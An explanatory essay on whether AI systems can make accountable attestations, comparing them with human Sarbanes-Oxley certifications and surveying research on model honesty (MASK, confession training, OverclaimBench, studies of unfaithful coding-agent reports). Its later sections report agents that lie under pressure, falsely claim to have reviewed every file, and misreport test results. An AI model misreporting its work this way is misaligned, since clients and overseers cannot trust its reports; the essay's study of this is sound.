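# Can an AI system make an attestation that carries accountability?

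## What makes a human attestation binding

An attestation is a formal statement that something is true, made for others to rely on by a party who must answer for it if it is false. An auditor makes one when she signs an opinion on a company's accounts, a finance chief when he certifies an annual report, and an engineer when she signs a safety report. AI systems now write such statements and do much of the work behind them, so a bank, a regulator or a customer may receive one without knowing whether it binds anyone. Knowing what binds a human signer helps them judge this.

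A human auditor might sign a security audit that ends with the line "all 40 access controls were tested, with no exceptions". An access control is a rule or mechanism that determines who can get into a system, and an exception is a test that the control failed. If it later emerges that she tested 31 controls and guessed at the other nine, the client can demand her working papers, her firm can dismiss her, her professional body can expel her, and a customer who lost data through one of the nine can sue. She knew this when she signed, which is a large part of why the client believed her.

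An AI agent could write the same nine words. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making such predictions one small piece at a time. An AI agent is a language model inside software that lets it act. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the result as text, and this repeats until the model writes its closing report. The software can keep a transcript of the run. A full transcript contains the user's instructions, the text the model wrote, each exact command and its result, and the closing report. For the access-control job, it would contain the test commands for every control the agent tested and, at the end, the line about all 40. The model wrote that line by prediction, like the rest of its text, and nothing in this method forces the number in the report to equal the number of tests in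 the log. If the two differ, a client with the transcript can find out, but it is much less clear whom the client can dismiss, strike off or sue.

### What an attestation adds to an assertion

An attestation is a formal kind of assertion, and asserting, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, is the act of claiming that something is the case. Someone can say words without asserting them, a point that goes back to the German logician Gottlob Frege. For example, someone who says "if it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" does not assert that it is raining. Similarly, a draft audit report contains the line about the 40 controls, but nobody has yet put it forward as true.

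J. L. Austin, the philosopher who founded speech act theory, noticed that assertions can go wrong in the same ways as promises. A lie is insincere, much like a promise the speaker does not intend to keep. Ordinary assertion therefore already requires the speaker to be sincere. Many philosophers hold that it also commits the speaker to some degree, though they disagree about how much. They also disagree about the norm of assertion, the rule on what a speaker must know or have reason to believe before asserting something.

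An attestation adds to this a named signer, a set form, an expected reader and a penalty. The Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *Annual Report Attestation* is a very short example. In its single sentence, an officer certifies that the information in an annual report "is complete and accurate to the best of my knowledge". The form then has blanks for the officer's name, title, address, direct phone number, email, signature and date, so the regulator, who is the expected reader, knows whom to contact. Because the wording is fixed, an officer with doubts cannot soften the sentence and can only decline to sign it. Austin counted using the wrong formula in a legal procedure as one way an act can misfire. A form like this need not mention the penalty, because the law sets it.

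### The Sarbanes-Oxley certifications

Officers of US public companies sign a much more demanding attestation every quarter. Congress created the requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, after the collapse of Enron and other accounting scandals. Section 302, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, directs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, to make chief executives and chief financial officers certify each quarterly and annual report. Section 906 adds a shorter certification with criminal penalties.

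Under section 302, the officer states that he or she has reviewed the report. The officer also states, "based on the officer's knowledge", that the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission, and that the financial statements fairly present the company's condition and results. A fact is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor. In the rule that put the section into effect, *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), the SEC interpreted "fairly present" as requiring more than compliance with generally accepted accounting principles. Figures can follow those principles and still mislead investors, so the officer also certifies that the overall picture is fair.

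In the rest of the certification, the officers state that they are responsible for the company's disclosure controls, the procedures that collect what a report must contain and pass it up to management. They state that they have designed these controls to bring them material information, and that they have checked whether the controls work. They also state that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in the company's financial controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in those controls. The SEC has amended some of this wording since 2002.

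The officer certifies in the first person. Freedom Holding Corp.'s *Certification of Principal Financial Officer* opens with "I, Evgeniy Ler, certify that", followed by numbered statements. In its 2002 rule, the SEC forbade any change to the certification's wording, "even if the change would appear to be inconsequential in nature". The eCFR's *Certification of disclosure in annual and quarterly reports*, the online text of the rule as of August 2026, also bars anyone else from signing for the officer under "a power of attorney or other form of confirming authority".

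A unit investment trust is a fixed portfolio of securities that nobody manages, so it has no chief executive or finance chief to sign for it. The SEC still required a signature on the trust's behalf from someone doing comparable work at its sponsor, trustee, depositor or custodian.

The section 906 certification, which is section 1350 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, is shorter. The two officers certify that the report "fully complies" with the reporting requirements of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and that its information fairly presents the company's finances and results. FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* lists two tiers of penalties. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it falls short faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to ten years in prison, or both. If the officer does so "willfully", the limits rise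 to $5 million and 20 years. The section doesn't define "willfully", and because the higher tier also requires knowledge, courts must decide what separates the two.

Both certifications look likely to stay. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter. The law firm SRFC noted in a summary of the plan that the half-yearly report would still need both certifications. The plan was still a proposal in late November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) criticised the SEC's estimate of the plan's benefits.

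### The four conditions

Sincerity, commitment, sanction and reliance make a certification bind the person who signs it, and James Miller's case has all four. Miller was finance chief of Barrett Business Services, a human-resources company in Vancouver, Washington, from 2008 to 2016. Wolf (2023) reported in *Former CFO at Vancouver's Barrett Business Services to serve 15 days* that Miller used 29 false entries to book $12 million of workers' compensation costs as payroll taxes and other expenses, then certified the company's 2013 annual report. In August 2023 a federal judge sentenced him to 15 days in prison.

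Sincerity is the match between what a speaker states and what the speaker holds to be true. The section 302 form builds this in with the words "based on my knowledge". An officer whom a subordinate has deceived can sign a false report sincerely, just as an auditor can sincerely write "40" after an honest miscount. The qualifier seems to reward an officer for knowing little. The statements about disclosure controls partly address this because they have no such qualifier, and an officer who has certified the channels for reporting bad news to senior management would struggle to plead that none arrived. The section 906 certificate also lacks the words "to my knowledge", but the prosecutor has to prove knowledge before the penalties apply. This was easy in Miller's case because he was behind the false entries himself, and the judge told him, "You knew what you were doing."

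Commitment is a speaker's duty to defend a statement when challenged or to withdraw it. Much of the work this requires of an officer comes before signing. In 2002 the SEC estimated that each annual report by a foreign company would take an extra five hours, for "reading and thinking critically about" the report. For a large company, that is enough time only if the officer relies on staff and the controls beneath them, and an officer could certify numbers prepared by an AI in the same way. The duty continues after signing. Miller hid the false entries for three years, and the company fired him when he disclosed them in 2016, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington, in *Former CFO of Vancouver Business Management Company Indicted*. He pleaded guilty after years of shareholder lawsuits and an SEC fraud investigation.

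A sanction is a penalty, from lost credibility to prison, that others impose on a speaker for a false or groundless statement. Besides the penalties in section 1350, a false certifier can face an action by the SEC, and both the SEC and private investors can sue under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against securities fraud. Miller was sanctioned even though he had told a staff accountant to initial each false entry so that it looked like the accountant's work.

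The criminal penalties depend on what the signer knew, so they are only as strong as the proof of that knowledge. The Department of Justice's *Former HealthSouth Chief Financial Officer Agrees to Plead Guilty* (2003) announced what prosecutors believed to be the first charge of false certification under the Act. Two weeks after the Act became law, Weston Smith, finance chief of the healthcare company HealthSouth, had joined in certifying a quarterly report that overstated total assets by about $1.5 billion. HealthSouth's founder, Richard Scrushy, was the first chief executive to face charges under the Act. A jury acquitted him of all charges, although five of the company's former finance chiefs testified against him, as PBS reported in *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges*. Juries don't give reasons for their verdicts, so the acquittal may not have depended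 on what he knew. Miller's 15 days were also far below either maximum in section 1350.

Reliance is acting on a statement in a way that causes loss if it is false. Investors rely on certified figures when they buy or hold shares. Auditors also start from these figures. *Financial Assurance* (2024), by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, describes financial audits as reviews of claims that management has certified. At Miller's sentencing, the judge said that people have "to be able to rely on the fact that financial statements are accurate". Some people who sent comments to NTIA want to copy this arrangement for AI. Public companies that build or use AI would assess their internal controls over AI risk every year, and auditors would attest to the assessment. Under that scheme, people rather than AI systems would make the attestations.

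A statement can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. An anonymous note to the client about the nine untested controls may be sincere, and the client may act on it, but it commits nobody and exposes nobody to a penalty. An auditor who marks her letter "for internal discussion only" stays answerable to her client while warning outsiders not to rely on it. A careless signer's rich employer may compensate the client well, even if the signer never formed a considered view on whether the statement was true.

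### Accountability to a forum

A signature is binding only if somebody is entitled to hold the signer to it. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun 2025) uses a general definition of accountability taken from Mark Bovens and others. A party is accountable to a forum if the forum can demand information about what the party did, discuss it with the party, pass judgement and impose a sanction. The forum may be a court, a regulator, a client or anyone else with those powers. Kun's historical example is Magna Carta, the charter of 1215 under which the English barons were to elect 25 of their number to watch over the king. Any four of the 25 could bring him a grievance and claim redress, backed by the threat of force.

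Kun describes the process as a chain. Someone delegates a task to a party, the forum asks for an explanation, the party responds, the two sides debate, the forum judges and then sanctions, and the party changes its behavior. The forum can ask for more information if it is not ready to judge. In the auditor's case, the client asks for the papers on all 40 controls and she produces 31. They argue over whether a test of one control can stand in for a test of a similar one, her professional body suspends her, and her next report gives a proper count. Kun regards the last step, the change in behavior, as the purpose of the process. Bovens similarly noted that many officials adjust their policies in advance because they expect a forum to judge them badly.

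Scholars disagree about which sanctions accountability requires. Kun holds that there is no accountability without a sanction. The political scientist Staffan Lindberg, whom Kun cites, counts only sanctions for failing to answer or for answering inadequately. On Lindberg's view, the auditor would have been accountable once she had fully explained the nine missing tests, whatever happened to her afterwards. Attestations need a wider notion that includes sanctions for the false statement, because section 1350 makes a knowingly false certificate a crime even if the officer later explains it frankly.

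Kun is pessimistic about today's AI because in too many cases people cannot question it or discuss things with it, let alone sanction it. The complaint about questioning and discussion fits a program that scores loan applications better than a language model, which will reply to almost any question. But replies are easy to produce, and Kun points out that a forum can often get detailed information about the work only if the party cooperates. An agent's transcript provides some of that information, but it doesn't give the forum a way to sanction the agent.

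Kun's chapter also moves between two arrangements, and the difference matters for an attestation. Sometimes the AI itself answers to the forum. Elsewhere a responsible party, such as the developer, answers questions about the AI, and the forum's sanctions lead to changes in later versions of the software. In that second arrangement, the party answering did not make the statement. An audit firm is in much the same position when one of its auditors signs, but contracts and professional rules tie the firm to her signature. A client who receives an AI agent's report has to find out whether any contract or rule ties a responsible party to it.

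### Attestation in the computing sense

Computer engineers also use "attestation" to mean a cryptographically signed record of what software ran or what a file contained. A program first computes a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character of the original. The holder of a secret key signs the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. In the hardware version, a chip hashes a program as it loads and signs the result, so that a remote customer can confirm which program was running.

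The official file of section 1350 has a seal of this kind. At the foot of the page in the U.S. Code, the government's printing office "attests" that nobody has changed the file since its release. The same page contains a misprint from the original statute, "pf" for "of", which an editor's footnote points out. The seal covers the misprint too, so checking it shows only that the copy is intact, not whether the text is correct.

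An agent's transcript could have the same protection. The client would then know that nobody had added a test or deleted a failure after the run, which matters because an altered log is useless as evidence. But the check only compares the log with its own fingerprint, so it would pass a log that contains 31 tests and a closing line that gives the total as 40. Whoever holds the key has not promised to explain the nine missing tests or to pay for the damage.

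## Whether the AI's statement is sincere and matches its work

A transcript with 31 tests shows that the line about 40 is wrong, but not why the agent wrote it. The model may have lost count, or it may have represented the right number internally and written a different one. If a human auditor did the same, the first would be a mistake and the second a lie.

### Accuracy, honesty and the record

A report is accurate if it matches the facts. It is honest if it matches what the model represents as true, which is as close as an AI system comes to sincerity. It is faithful to the record if it describes the work the transcript shows.

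A report can be accurate, honest or faithful to the record without being all three. If the nine untested controls all happen to work, a report that every control works would be accurate, even though the agent had no evidence for those nine. If the agent runs all 40 tests with a broken tool that always returns "pass", its report would be honest and faithful to the record, but some of the controls might still let intruders in. If the agent miscounts 31 tests as 40, its report is honest but neither accurate nor faithful to the record.

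Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) objected in *The MASK Benchmark* that AI developers often measure accuracy and call it honesty. Their example is Anthropic, which in 2023 described its honesty tests as checking whether a model provides "accurate and factual information". A model that has learned more facts will score higher on such a test, even if it contradicts what it has learned as readily as before.

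In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans and colleagues called a system truthful if it avoids stating falsehoods, and honest if it avoids stating what it does not believe. They wanted standards for truthfulness because outsiders can check a statement against the facts more easily than against a machine's beliefs. Their proposed standard would cover "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that were likely to be false and that the system could feasibly have recognised as such. Later researchers who tried to measure honesty had to decide what counts as a model's belief.

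### Whether a model has beliefs

A model can be sincere or insincere only if it has something like beliefs. Some researchers think models do, because their answers are consistent across different questions. For example, a model that names Paris as the capital of France will also direct someone in southern France to Paris when they ask the way to the capital. Ren and colleagues cite this kind of behavior, along with studies of models' internal workings, as growing evidence that models hold beliefs "in a meaningful sense".

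Sceptics reply that a model learned from text by millions of people who disagreed with one another, and that it can continue a text in the voice of any of them. One reader made this objection in a comment on *Superintelligence Strategy*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter issue that presented the MASK results. The reader rejected the words "dishonesty" and "intentional deception", and suggested that more capable models are also better at playing whatever role a prompt implies. On this view, a model that says something false while playing a role isn't lying, just as an actor who confesses to murder on stage isn't lying.

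This objection does little to reassure someone relying on an attestation. The careful auditor who has tested every control is also a role, and a model may adopt it at the end of a job because audit reports usually end that way. Unlike a theatre audience, the client who receives the report has no warning that the model is playing a role.

Ren and colleagues left the philosophical question open and used a working definition. A model's belief is the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing in the prompt presses it to deceive, as long as that answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. A model lies if it makes a statement that differs from its belief, intending someone to believe the statement. Under this definition, a model can be wrong without lying, because its belief may be false.

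The definition doesn't require consciousness, but it gives the neutral question a special status. A sceptic can say that the model is still playing a role, the helpful assistant, when it answers that question. Work reports raise another difficulty because the number of tests is in the transcript, unlike the capital of France, which the model learned in training. The model can write its closing line without drawing on the transcript, so it may have no belief about the number. The line about 40 would then be neither sincere nor a lie, but what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit", meaning speech that is indifferent to the truth.

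### Honesty under pressure

MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built the test with the data company Scale AI. It has about 1,500 items, 500 of them private so that developers cannot train on them. A typical item works as follows:

1. The testers choose a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.)
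2. They give the model a pressure prompt, which describes a situation where a false answer would serve some purpose, such as a grant proposal or a press statement. People wrote these prompts by hand.
3. They ask the model the same question three times without the pressure. If it is a yes-or-no question, they add two related questions. A model whose answers conflict counts as having no belief.
4. A second language model reduces each answer to a value for the proposition, and a program compares the values. If the answer under pressure differs from the belief, the model has lied.

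Some items skip the third step and give the model instructions that contain the relevant facts but encourage it to tell the user something else. These items are the closest to an audit, where the true count is in the transcript and the client wants to hear a higher one.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models in 2025 and found that none was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Among the ten models whose lie rates they listed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, on 26.6% of items, and Grok 2 lied most, on 63.0%. Across 27 models they compared, those trained with more compute had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match) but tended to be less honest (a correlation of −0.60).

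Honesty scores on the newest leaderboard, Scale Labs' *MASK*, range from 42.40 to 96.28 out of 100. Claude Sonnet 4, in its reasoning mode, scored 95.33, and Mistral Medium 3 scored 42.60. The top score has hardly changed since September 2025, when it was 96.13 on the older copy of the leaderboard, Scale AI's *MASK*.

A score of 96 means that the model lied on about 4% of items. The other 96% includes evasive answers and cases where the model had no stable belief, as well as truthful answers. The evasive and no-belief cases make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses. MASK counts only explicit falsehoods as lies, so a report that describes the tests on 31 controls and never mentions the other nine would pass. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, the automatic verdict agreed with theirs in 86.4% of cases, so about one verdict in seven was doubtful.

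Developers use MASK on their own models. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), training a model to be honest lowers its rate of lying. The changelog of xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) shows that the company corrected its MASK results for a later model within five days of publishing them. In 2025 xAI had set itself a limit of 50% for the rate of lying on MASK, and a week later it announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a rate of 71.9%. A critic's post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, quotes the company's reasoning that the results did "not currently pose serious concerns" because it expected people to use the model for coding and not as a general assistant. But coding agents routinely report on their own work to people who haven't watched them do it.

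### Training a model to confess

In ordinary training, a model that cuts corners can earn a high score by hiding it. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, by Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, describes an attempt to make models honest about their own conduct. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output on request, called a confession, that lists the ways in which its latest response broke its instructions or OpenAI's policies.

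The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, in a quarter of cases GPT-5 did the task and then reported on its compliance, and the team trained it on the report instead of the task. The confession is rewarded only for honesty, so a model that cheated on the task keeps its reward for the task and earns another for admitting the cheating. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explained the reasoning behind this design in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, comparing it to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can turn itself in, a passage that Willison (2026) quoted on his blog.

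The training doesn't need labels showing whether the model really complied, so it is easy to apply widely. Without those labels, though, a convincing false confession can fool the grader. The OpenAI team hypothesizes that this happens less often than with ordinary rewards, because a model that loses no reward by confessing has little to gain from a false account.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* reported that models admitted bad behavior in the confession even when they had hidden it in the main answer. The method also worked when the model wrote out no reasoning before answering. Most misses occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake, and OpenAI saw few signs of deliberate attempts to mislead. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* (2025) reported that the company presented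 the method as a proof of concept.

In the access-control audit, a confession would help if the model had internally represented nine of the results as guesses. If asked whether it had tested every control as instructed, it would then have reason to admit the guesses. If it had miscounted instead, it would probably repeat the figure of 40, and the client would have two sincere reports with the same error. The client would also have to know that a confession was available and ask for it.

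### Reading a model's internal activity

MASK and confessions both infer what a model represents as true from further text that the model writes. Some researchers instead study the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between reading a prompt and writing each piece of text. If researchers could interpret these reliably, they could check whether the model represented the sentence about 40 controls as false while writing it.

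Some evidence suggests that activations carry information about honesty. Ren and colleagues partly improved models' honesty scores using representation engineering, a family of methods that find and alter patterns in a model's activations. Reading activations could also work where a developer hides a model's written reasoning, or where the model solves a problem without writing any.

Reading the model's activations could distinguish an honest miscount from a statement the model represented as false. The same distinction determines how severely the law treats a human certifier. Activations would not show whether anyone had tested control 37, so a client would need the transcript to check that. Usually only the developer has access to the activations, so a client would have to trust the developer's reading of its own product.

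Anthropic's interpretability team studies the inner workings of models. In a December 2026 update on the team's priorities, Jack Lindsey wrote that tools for translating models' internal activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Comparing reports with the record

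Researchers can compare a model's report with its transcript without settling what the model believes. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, September 2026) did this on a large scale with a set of tasks called OverclaimBench. An overclaim is a report of work that the system's record shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. The term does not imply intent to deceive.

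The researchers gave agents five review jobs and asked for a one-page brief on each. Three concerned code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of a company's cloud infrastructure (100 files), and a decision on whether a payments service was ready for release (221 files). The other two concerned text: vetting 240 mathematical proofs, and planning a software team's next few weeks of work from 519 documents. The researchers had planted between one and four defects in each set of files, such as a disabled fraud alarm.

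They tested twelve models. Eight came from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, and each ran in its maker's coding software. The other four were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model did each job 20 times, except that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code jobs, which left 1,140 runs. The instructions did not pressure the agents to deceive anyone, and they asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. Each of the eight company models could take in all the files for a job at once.

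To measure coverage, the researchers found every line that appeared in only one file. They counted a file as opened if a command showed the agent at least one of these lines, whether the agent read the file directly or a search turned up the line. This rule is lenient, because one line was enough even for a long file. Files opened by subagents, the helper agents to which some agents delegate work, counted too.

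When the agent left files unopened, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the agent's report alongside the list of opened and unopened files and judged whether the report disclosed the gap, didn't mention it, or falsely claimed a full review. The researchers ran this judgement eight times for each report, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. This agreement shows that the judge was consistent, but not that it was right. Most of the split verdicts were between a false claim and an unmentioned gap, so they hardly affect the combined total for those two categories.

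In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, it falsely claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% its report did not mention the unopened files. In total, 80.4% of incomplete runs misled the reader, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Some reports overstated how much the model had read. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. In the release check, Claude Opus 5 reported reading all 221 modules, "not a sample", when it had left 46 unopened. Other reports were true but misleading. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had not opened 85 of them. Some reports were honest. In one review of the proofs, Claude Opus 5 gave the number it had read line by line and described 113 unread ones as "the main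 gap".

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%. The difference came from the unread files, not from the false claim itself. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to spot it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete. Their rate was higher partly because many of these admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hardest to find.

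Smyth and colleagues suspect that training causes these false claims. A grader who sees only the final report may prefer one that claims completeness to one that admits a gap, which would teach the model to claim completeness. They did not test this explanation. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by an earlier model, o3, and responded by rewarding models for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The three GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still falsely claimed a full review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs.

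The rates may not apply to other work. The researchers designed the jobs to require thoroughness, because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behavior. They also refined the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

### What a claim of full review is worth

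A client usually sees only the report and wants to know how likely a claim of full review is to be true. In OverclaimBench, at most 47% of such claims were true. Agents opened every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in another 409. Smyth and colleagues did not count how many of the 366 complete runs also claimed a full review, but if all of them did, 366 of 775 claims were true. The last column of the table gives the corresponding upper limit for each model.

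| Model | Runs | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Left a gap unmentioned | Falsely claimed full review | Most claims that could be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 55% |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 69% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 100 | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 33% |
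| GPT-5.6-terra | 100 | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 56% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 44% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 51% |
| All | 1,140 | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 47% |

Grok-4.6 has the highest limit because it seldom claimed a full review at all. It more often left the gap unmentioned.

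The 47% is based on a loose standard, under which a file counts as reviewed if the agent saw one line of it. Agents read every line in only 19.3% of runs (about 220). If all 366 complete runs had claimed to have read everything in full, only about 28% of the 775 claims would have been strictly true.

Suppose audits of the 40 access controls went the same way. Out of 100 audits, the agent would test every control in 32. In another 36, it would skip some but still report that it had tested all 40. Even if every complete audit also reported this, only 32 of the 68 reports with that claim would be true. A client who knew these rates would put the chance of a complete audit at 32% before reading the report, and at most 47% after reading the claim.

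An actual audit of 40 controls might go much better, because 40 controls are far fewer than 519 documents and running a test differs from reading a file. How the work is organized also matters. Smyth and colleagues did another 1,200 runs with six of the models. In half of these runs they told the agent to delegate substantial parts of the review to subagents, and in the other half they forbade it. With delegation, incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, and the share of planted defects that agents reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%.

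When a review was incomplete, the report misled the reader 80.7% of the time without delegation and 93.8% of the time with it. The increase came from the Claude models, since the GPT models already misled the reader in nearly every incomplete run. But the total number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, because many more reviews were complete. By the same calculation as before, at most 55% of claims of full review were true without delegation, and at most 81% with it. Delegation therefore made a claim of full review more believable, but made a report that didn't mention any gap harder to interpret.

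A client can't tell from the sentence itself which of these conditions applied. Counting the distinct controls in the transcript would settle the matter.

### False reports in everyday work

Developers meet the same problem in real jobs as in OverclaimBench's invented ones. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports from conversations between developers and coding agents in public software projects. They checked each report against the agent's earlier records. In 162 (37%), they found at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. They did not count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent had not tested it. The developers had all opted into logging, so results may differ for private company projects.

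Yang and colleagues collected 339 false claims that agents had admitted after users challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved, often after real effort. In one case the agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". In another it created four to-do files next to six existing ones and reported a total of 14 instead of 10. Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out such a problem.

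Agents also make false claims of success on standard tests. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) examined five models on tasks drawn from professional work. They re-ran each task's grading program on the agent's saved output and compared the result with the agent's closing message. Of 97 tasks, they confirmed false claims of success on 17 for Claude Opus 5 and 55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the other models in between. They call these claims lies, but state that their method shows only that a report was false, not that the agent knew it was.

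Newer models may make fewer false claims. On a second set of tasks, Sediqin and colleagues found fewer from GPT-6.1 Sol than from GPT-5.6 Sol, and fewer from Claude Opus 5.5 than from Claude Opus 5, but only the difference between the GPT models was statistically significant. OverclaimBench tested neither of the newer models. Among the models it tested, the more capable ones in a family were no more candid about incomplete reviews than the less capable ones.

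Research papers written by AI agents show a similar spread. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote fifteen papers and an AI judge checked whether the papers matched the work the agents had done. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed the judge's integrity check. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of those 21, but it was also the judge. When the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 judge a sample of 30 papers, it passed twice as many of them as GPT-6 Astra had, but it too rated the OpenAI agents' papers the most faithful.

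The mismatches were often small. One paper reported ten repetitions of an experiment when the agent had run nine, and another reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320. Reporting 40 tests after running 31 is a similar mismatch.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then asked where the false numbers came from. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand and found 53 results without proper support. Of these, 47 were in the agent's own files but attached to something else, such as a standard deviation reported as a mean, or the baseline method's score reported as the new method's. The researchers could find no source for the other six, which the agent may have computed and not saved. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, they estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were real results reported as something else.

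In this study, a program that searched the files for each reported number accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported ones, because those numbers usually appeared somewhere in the files. The researchers wrote a stricter program that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the files. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were sound. However, it left most sound numbers uncertified, so a missing certificate is not evidence of error.

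AI systems can also do the checking, with uneven results. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the evidence that the human labellers had seen, it recognised nearly all the sound numbers but accepted 19 of the 47 misplaced ones. Yang and colleagues built a checker on GPT-6 Astra, guided by their list of typical false claims. It caught 87% of unfaithful claims, compared with 60% when they only asked the same model to look for them. About one in eleven of the claims the checker flagged was actually faithful.

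A careless checker could easily accept the figure of 40 in the access-control report. The number also appears in the client's instructions and in the list of controls, so any search of the agent's files would find it. To confirm the figure, the checker has to match it to 40 separate test commands and their results.

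## Whether the AI can answer for its statement later

Suppose an intruder gets past control 37 six months after the client received the access-control report. The client asks what the statement about all 40 controls was based on. A human auditor would have to produce her papers for control 37 or withdraw the statement. An AI agent may have stopped running as soon as it delivered the report, and its developer may have replaced the model since.

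### Commitment to a statement

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce compared asserting something to signing a contract or taking an oath. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that a false assertion makes the speaker "liable to the penalties of the social law" unless the speaker has a good excuse. Robert Brandom, a later American philosopher, held that someone who asserts a claim must defend it against legitimate challenges and also authorises listeners to assert whatever follows from it. A client with the auditor's report may therefore tell an insurer that control 37 passed its test. John MacFarlane added that a speaker who relied on someone else's word can refer a challenge back to that person, so the client can send the insurer's questions to the auditor.

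Marsili's *The definition of assertion* (2024) separates two ideas that philosophers often call "commitment". A speaker is "accountable" for a statement, in his narrow sense, if others may criticise or penalise the speaker should it prove false. A speaker has "discursive responsibility" for a statement if the speaker must show that it is true or take it back when someone legitimately challenges it. He defines committing to a statement as doing something that brings on both. His accountability belongs under sanction, one of the four conditions for a binding attestation. The client needs discursive responsibility when asking about control 37.

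A speaker can be open to blame for a false claim without having to defend it, and vice versa. In one of Marsili's examples, a man at a staff dinner bets that two absent colleagues are in bed together, although he never invited one of them and had begged the other to stay late at work. If someone asks how he knows, he can reply that he was only guessing, but the others may still blame him for the suggestion. A speaker in a debating contest, by contrast, has to argue for her assigned side when challenged, but nobody is entitled to blame her if it is false.

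Committing oneself to a proposition is not enough to assert it. The philosopher Peter Pagin imagined someone declaring, "I hereby commit myself to the following proposition: Socrates never existed." The speaker has accepted blame if the proposition is false and a duty to defend it, but has not claimed that Socrates never existed, and could add without contradiction that he did. Marsili's final definition therefore requires that a speaker utter a sentence with the proposition as its content, thereby present the proposition as true, and thereby become committed to it. Presenting a proposition as true means performing an act that counts as correct only if the proposition is true.

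The agent's statement about the 40 controls has the same content as the auditor's and reads as a claim of fact, so the doubt is about the third part. A software vendor could also be in the position Pagin described. If its contract accepted blame for anything its agent wrote and promised to defend it, the vendor would be committed to that statement without having told the client that anyone tested control 37.

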